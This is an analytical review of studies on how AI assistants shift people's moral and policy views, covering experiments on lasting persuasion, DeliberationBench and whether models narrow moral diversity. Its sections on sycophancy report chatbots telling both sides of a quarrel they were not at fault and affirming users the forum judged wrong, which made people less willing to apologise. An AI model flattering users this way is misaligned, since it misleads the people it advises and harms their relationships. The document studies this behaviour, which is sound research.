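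*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* found the reverse of Study 3. An AI's answers changed moral judgments when they included reasoning, but had little effect without it. In Study 3, the bare recommendation came inside a paragraph that looked like advice, so people reading quickly may have mistaken it for reasoning.

Participants' explanations don't settle whether reasons changed their minds. In Study 3, people who read good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but their views had changed only slightly more than those of people who read none. In the conspiracy experiments, people who changed their minds overwhelmingly credited the AI's facts and logic. They may have been right, but the experiment that removed the facts is much better evidence for this than what they said.

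### Opposite principles that both last

Landes and colleagues suspect the effects were short-lived, but they did not follow up with their participants. Lyu and colleagues included a follow-up in their three-stage experiment with 124 people. Participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

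In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a large benefit, so rules and consequences conflict. The other ten describe similar acts with smaller benefits, where rules and consequences both count against the act. Each person gets two separate scores. If she rejects a share *s* of the small-benefit acts and a share *l* of the large-benefit acts, her leaning toward consequences is *U* = *s* − *l*, and her leaning toward rules is *l* ÷ (1 − *U*). Someone who rejects nine of the ten small-benefit acts and five of the ten large-benefit acts scores 0.4 for consequences and 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 0.83, for rules. The researchers then standardised the scores, so negative numbers mean below average.

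| Model and leaning | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-minded model, leaning toward rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Consequence-minded model, leaning toward consequences | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

After two weeks, the people who had talked to the rule-minded model kept about 72% of their shift, and the others kept about 81%. Only the decline in the rule-minded group was statistically significant.

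Both shifts lasted, although the models favoured opposite answers whenever a harmful act would do great good. If those dilemmas have right answers, one of the models was pushing people towards a wrong answer in each one. The fact that a shift lasts therefore cannot be a sign that the new view is correct.

It is harder to say whether participants changed their minds for good reasons. Philosophers have good arguments both for following rules and for judging acts by their consequences, and each participant may have weighed the arguments she heard and found them convincing. But the researchers assigned the models at random, so chance decided which arguments she heard, and two weeks later her view still depended on which model she had been assigned. Someone can accept the reasons for her view and still hold it because of who chose the reasons she heard. An assistant that argues well for one side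 could leave millions of people with considered, lasting views opposite to those they would have formed with a different assistant.

The experiment also made it easy for changed judgments to look lasting. People judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. Of the 160 who signed up, 34 did not finish all three stages.

The 53-person experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* supports the same inference, and in it the same people shifted both ways. Participants rated how immoral various acts were from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Strict arguments raised ratings from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and lenient ones lowered them from 7.5 to 7.1. Neither change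 had faded after about two weeks. Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle anyway, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction, but the researchers report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation.

People's views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers shifted much less consistently. We might expect someone who has come to see an act as worse for good reasons to want a harsher punishment, so the change may have been shallow. But this evidence is weak, because the researchers had told the chatbot to try to change only ratings of immorality, and people often think an act is very wrong without wanting anyone punished for it.

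The second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, with 274 Americans, looked for effects on political views. After discussing the dilemmas, people rated 11 proposed new laws that the models had not mentioned. The rule-minded model strengthened people's leaning toward rules, which lowered their agreement with ten of the proposals and their willingness to vote for all eleven. The largest effect was about half a point on a seven-point scale, for a law guaranteeing freedom to have an abortion. The effect for legalising euthanasia was about a fifth of a point. The consequence-minded model had no such effect.

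These are estimates of an indirect path, from the model to people's moral leanings and from those leanings to their policy views. The researchers assigned the models at random but could not assign leanings, so some other difference between people who care more and less about rules may explain part of the link between leanings and policy views. The same people became less supportive of both abortion freedom and torturing terrorists, so the pattern is not consistently left-wing or right-wing. Every proposal was a change to the law, and Lyu and colleagues think a stronger leaning toward rules makes people warier of acting at all. That would resemble the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found in the models.

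If the effect is real, it is a problem for any simple test of whether influence is earned. A person who has come to care more about rules and applies them to a new law is doing what moral understanding requires. But nobody gave her a reason to oppose compulsory vaccination, and she might be surprised to learn that a conversation about other dilemmas had affected her view of it.

### How to separate reasons from authority

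A better experiment would start with dilemmas where the most important consideration isn't obvious. For example, one could describe a woman whose husband monitors her phone and ask whether a friend should suggest couples counselling. Many people won't know why specialists advise against it, so they could learn something from a good reason.

The researchers would divide participants at random into five groups. The first would answer twice, to show how much answers drift on their own. The second would get a recommendation without reasons, and the third would get reasons without a recommendation. The fourth and fifth would get a recommendation with reasons, which would be sound for the fourth group and plausible but flawed for the fifth. The flawed reasons need to be plausible because absurd ones about sentient laptops show only that people notice nonsense. If people weigh reasons, sound ones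 should move them further than subtly bad ones, and reasons alone should move them too. If they defer to the AI, a recommendation should work about equally well whatever plausible reasons come with it.

An adviser's verdict and its reasons can also vary independently. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 people compared AI advisers whose decisions, reasons or both matched the participants' values. When seeking advice, they most often preferred one that argued from the values they cared about but recommended the opposite decision. The experiment measured which adviser people preferred, but the same method could measure which one changes their answers. An adviser that starts from a user's own values could be helping her reason or using those values to sway her, so researchers would still need to check whether its arguments were sound.

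A second stage would tell half the participants in each group that the researchers had chosen the recommended side by tossing a coin. Someone who changed her mind only because the AI recommended it would then have no basis for her new view, while someone who saw a good reason would still have that reason. If a group had moved 10 points and fell back 7 after the announcement, most of its movement had rested on the AI's authority. People often keep a belief after learning that its source was worthless, so this test would probably understate how much they had deferred to the AI.

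Some weeks later, the researchers would return with new cases that involve the same consideration in a different setting and ask people to explain their answers in their own words. They would then present the best case for the other side, as the organisers of a deliberative poll do. Each group in Lyu's experiment could have talked to the other group's model at this stage. If everyone had moved to the side they heard last, the first change would have had little to do with judging which arguments were better. Costello and Pelrine's participants come closest to having heard both sides. Those who first heard a version of GPT-4o without safeguards argue for a conspiracy theory, and then heard the correction, ended up believing the theory about 6 points less than they had at the start. But the researchers had also told them that the AI had misled them, so the correction undermined the AI's authority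 as well as its arguments.

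## Whether assistants draw people toward one view or toward their own

The case for convergence and the fear of a brittle consensus both depend on assistants pulling people's views together. An assistant that agreed with whoever was asking would instead push their views apart. A strict parent and a lenient one could each consult it, come away more confident in their own approach, and disagree more than before.

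Researchers noticed this kind of sycophancy early. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five early chatbots 333 opinions on subjects such as abortion and feminism. On average, the chatbots agreed with an opinion about three times as often as they disagreed.

### Both sides of the same quarrel

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models side with whoever tells the story, using 1,591 conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum had decided that the poster was not at fault. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each post as the other person might have told it, then asked eleven models for a one-word verdict on each version.

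In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother after her mother told her "you know nothing". In the other version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother, while GPT-4o cleared them both. On average, the models cleared both sides in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, and over 60% for five of the seven downloadable models.

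The 48% probably overstates how much the models flattered people. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details, and that the measured rate was 13 percentage points lower on the more faithful ones. If the rewriting removed what made the mother look bad, clearing her may have been reasonable. The forum never voted on the rewritten posts, so nobody knows how often people would also have cleared both sides.

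A model that rarely blames anyone will also clear both sides, whoever is asking. If a model cleared 85% of narrators at random, it would clear both sides in about 72% of pairs. When Cheng, Yu and colleagues retold the stories in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the quarrel, GPT-4o still cleared both sides 35% of the time, down from 40%, and the rates for two Llama models hardly changed. Some of what looks like siding with the user may therefore be leniency toward whoever is at the centre of the story. Either way, the mother and daughter could each ask an assistant and hear that she did nothing wrong.

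Most research of this kind tests models through developer interfaces, not the apps that ordinary people use. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four assistants both ways on posts from the same forum. They counted four behaviours: comforting the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing of events, and telling each side of a quarrel that it was not at fault.

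| Assistant | Sycophantic through the developers' interface | Sycophantic in the public app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Comfort and tact are often appropriate, so these totals are not rates of bad advice. Clearing both sides is harder to defend. ChatGPT did this 24 points more often in its app than through the developers' interface, while DeepSeek did it less often in its app (43% of pairs) than through the interface (82%). Klem and Peters can't say which features of the apps cause the differences, but their results suggest that most published tests understate how much agreement people get from the three American assistants.

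Human ratings may encourage assistants to validate users. Cheng, Yu and colleagues examined datasets that companies and researchers use for post-training. Among replies to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred ones validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The difference is small, but training repeats it over many thousands of comparisons.

### What agreement does to the person who gets it

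*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people on how sycophantic replies affect users. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Half got a chatbot that affirmed what they had done about as often as commercial assistants do, and the others got one that did not.

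People who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. They trusted that chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, whether people thought the reply came from a person or an AI made no significant difference. The 2025 preprint of the study also reports that the affirming chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view.

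Everyone in these experiments received a reply, so the results don't show how sure people would have been without advice. The affirming chatbot may have made people surer, the other one may have made them less sure, or both. The results still count against the claim that people who start furthest from a good view gain most from an assistant. People who have behaved badly and half suspect it most need a second opinion, but on posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the eleven models that Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested affirmed the writer 51% of the time.

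If both people in a quarrel consulted a chatbot that tends to side with its user, they would probably end up further apart. To test this, researchers would have to recruit both people.

### A forecast built on simulated users

According to UnHerd, Burn-Murdoch's analysis, which found that chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions, did not account for any of this. His users were language models, half of them instructed to hold beliefs taken from survey data. After each conversation, he calculated the user's new opinion by weighting their old opinion at 80% and the chatbot's reply at 20%. So a user at 90 on a scale of 0 to 100 who got a reply at 60 would move to 84. The critic, James Rosen-Birch, objects that the persuasion study Burn-Murdoch cited for these weights does not support them, because its chatbots were told to persuade.

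Under the formula, sycophancy can also do little harm. If the chatbot agrees with a user at 90, she stays at 90, and she can become more extreme only if the chatbot is more extreme than she is. But the people in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiments may have become surer of themselves from agreement alone. Rosen-Birch's criticism still goes a little too far, because the chatbots pushed toward the middle even when they knew the user's politics.

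An experiment with real people partly supports Burn-Murdoch. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with another player or how to invest. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made a choice, some of them after chatting with an AI. The AI was sycophantic by the researchers' measures, since it gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations narrower among those who chatted than among those who didn't. The effect was about the same for tasks with a moral trade-off as for the rest. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would push people apart.

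When Conlon and Schwardmann told the AI to be more sycophantic, most of the narrowing disappeared, but people still ended up no further apart than without a chat. Sycophancy therefore pulled people toward their own side, but the rest of the advice outweighed it. This is probably because the AI also gave people useful information, since the ordinary version improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer too. Its opening replies were about average in sycophancy compared with those of 54 other models.

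Their participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, whereas Cheng, Lee and colleagues' participants preferred the affirming chatbot. These findings are compatible because the first study compared ordinary agreement with extreme agreement, while the second compared ordinary agreement with little. People seem to like some agreement but not an extreme amount.

It is less clear whether an assistant would have the same effect in a quarrel as in the investment decision. An assistant can give an investor new information, but its information about a quarrel comes only from the user. People also care more about being told that they treated a sister well than about being told that they divided an experimenter's money well. Conlon and Schwardmann's result therefore probably applies more to unfamiliar, impersonal questions than to a person's own conduct.

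### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), the largest of these experiments, tested both whether AI moves people closer together and whether it moves them in a good direction. It compared the AI's influence with results from Fishkin's deliberative polls, which survey people before and after an organised discussion. People who disagree about whether a tax should rise may still agree that such a discussion is a fair way to change someone's mind. If conversations with an AI shift opinion in the same direction as the discussions did, that is some evidence that the AI's influence is good.

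The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, energy, voting rules and how chatbots should behave. In the new experiment, 4,088 Americans each rated, from 0 to 10, the proposals on one of 12 topics. Three-quarters of them then discussed the topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The rest were a control group and chatted with a model about travel. Everyone then rated the proposals again. The policy discussions lasted about ten minutes, and about 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed as a result.

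Average opinion on the proposals tended to move the way it had moved in the polls. The association was statistically significant for both the political and the chatbot proposals, and it held among people of different parties and starting opinions. It did not appear in the control group, so talking to a chatbot was not enough by itself to produce it. But the spread of opinion did not follow the polls.

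| Change between the two surveys | Deliberative polls | Conversations with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of people's ratings | Fell by 0.13 | Rose by 0.10 to 0.11 |
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | Fell by 0.31 | Rose by 0.03, not significant |

The ratings were more spread out after the conversations than before, but this is weak evidence that AI drives people apart. The increase was small on a scale of 0 to 10 and did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07). It is safer to conclude that the conversations did not bring people's views closer together the way the polls had.

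Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one explanation but did not test it. A simpler possibility is that participants in a poll sit with people who disagree with them, while a chatbot has no party, neighbourhood or personal stake. People's reactions may also depend on their starting views. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people talk to chatbots that argued from a political stance. Moderates seemed the easiest to convince, and some people with more extreme views held them more firmly when the chatbot disagreed. The researchers call these findings exploratory, but a pattern like this could shift the average view without bringing people's views closer together.

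The measure has weaknesses too. Hewitt and colleagues call it procedural, but it compares the direction in which opinions moved, so an AI that produced the same shifts by flattery would score just as well. They acknowledge that models may change minds in a different way than deliberation does. Poll organisers also choose what goes into the briefings. Every participant in both the polls and the experiment was American. The main weakness is that the proposals were policies, and a person can change her mind about ranked-choice voting without changing any moral view. No one has run the same comparison on moral questions like whether to keep supporting a brother.

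The policy result does fit other research on politics. Conlon and Schwardmann describe a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which ordinary chatbots had no effect on attitudes to four highly polarised issues. People with settled political loyalties may take in new information without moving toward the other side's views, while people facing an unfamiliar choice have weaker existing views to rely on.

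### One default or several

Even if assistants never flattered anyone, they would draw people toward one view only if they had similar defaults. They seemed to in DeliberationBench, where the six models had very similar effects on people's opinions, although people rated the conversations quite differently and liked GPT-5's least. *The Convergent Ethics of AI?* (Coleman, Neuman and colleagues, 2025) found that six leading models leaned toward care and fairness, as Kirgis found for 21 models.

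The models often disagree about particular quarrels. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had three models judge 1,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole and then debate their verdicts in pairs. GPT-4.1 initially cleared the writer in 79% to 85% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 55% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 51%. GPT-4.1 must therefore have disagreed with each of the others on at least 23% of the posts, though the pairs still agreed immediately on most of them.

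Smaller models differ even more. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), the average probability of a verdict that the writer was not at fault ranged from 23% for a small Llama model to 87% for GPT-4.1. Van Nuenen's four models rarely agreed on how to classify a relationship post, but they had 70 categories to choose from.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because two judges can care about the same things and still set different thresholds for blaming someone. A user of GPT-4.1 and a user of Gemini could both learn to think about a quarrel in terms of care and fairness but reach opposite verdicts on it.

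*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that models raise a much narrower range of considerations than people do. Nine of the models' ten most common values are also among people's ten most common, so the models mostly repeat popular values. They especially repeat autonomy, which accounts for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks whether it is all right not to pay for a brother's graduate school. People answer that family comes first, that the asker's own children have a stronger claim, or that helping would set those children a good example.

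Sycophancy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the researchers rewrote the posts in neutral terms, partly to reduce it. But they compared the models with a crowd of about 42 people who replied to each original post, and one commenter may mention only a value or two. Assistants could still narrow a society's moral discussion even if each is no narrower than the friend it replaces, because friends differ from one another. The models also did worst where people were most divided, often giving the same verdict every time they were asked. Prompting them with the values that people usually raise on a topic brought their verdicts much closer to the mix of human verdicts, but increased the variety of values by only 13%.

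A similar pattern appears across countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, put questions from international values surveys to GPT-4o-mini in the languages of the countries surveyed. The model's answers differed less between Western and non-Western countries than people's own answers did. On abortion, divorce and similar matters, they clustered around the range typical of rich Western democracies. On political violence, however, the model's answers differed more between countries than the public's did. The model was small and older, and the study did not test whether its answers changed anyone's views.

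### Better views without agreement

Suppose three people rate a proposal 3, 5 and 7 out of 10, and the best rating would be 8. After talking to an assistant, they rate it 3, 6 and 9. Their ratings are now further apart, but their average error has fallen from 3 to about 2.7. DeliberationBench may have found something like this, if the polls are a fair guide to which opinions are better.

Supporters of convergence could accept that result, because they mainly claim that people's views would improve, which can happen without agreement. But they would have to give up Matthews's hope, drawn from the age of network television, that AI will restore a shared picture of the world. They would also lose the argument that the people furthest from the best view gain most, since the person at 3 in the example started with the largest error and did not move.

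If assistants draw each person toward the views they already hold, critics who follow Mill would have less reason to fear that opposition will die out. But Mill also complained that people know only their own side of an argument, and an assistant can make that worse while leaving disagreement intact. Someone who hears mostly arguments for what she already believes may argue more fluently without ever meeting a serious objection, so two neighbours could hold opposite views that are both what Mill called dead dogmas.

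Lasting disagreement also does not protect a majority from a shared mistake. Suppose five people rate a proposal 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9, where anything above 5 counts as support, and the assistants they use all lower their ratings by 1.5 points. The ratings are as far apart as before, but the number of supporters has fallen from three to two. If the proposal was good, the majority is now wrong. The jury argument against a common adviser still applies when opinions stay diverse, as long as the assistants push people in the same direction. The six models in DeliberationBench pushed in much the same directions.

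On those proposals, the models' shared push mostly matched how deliberating citizens had changed their views, which is reassuring. But this is a correlation, so the models may still have moved people the other way on some proposals. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large differences of this kind one at a time, and consider them especially worrying when the change in opinion would benefit the company that made the model. Half of their topics were about how chatbots should behave.
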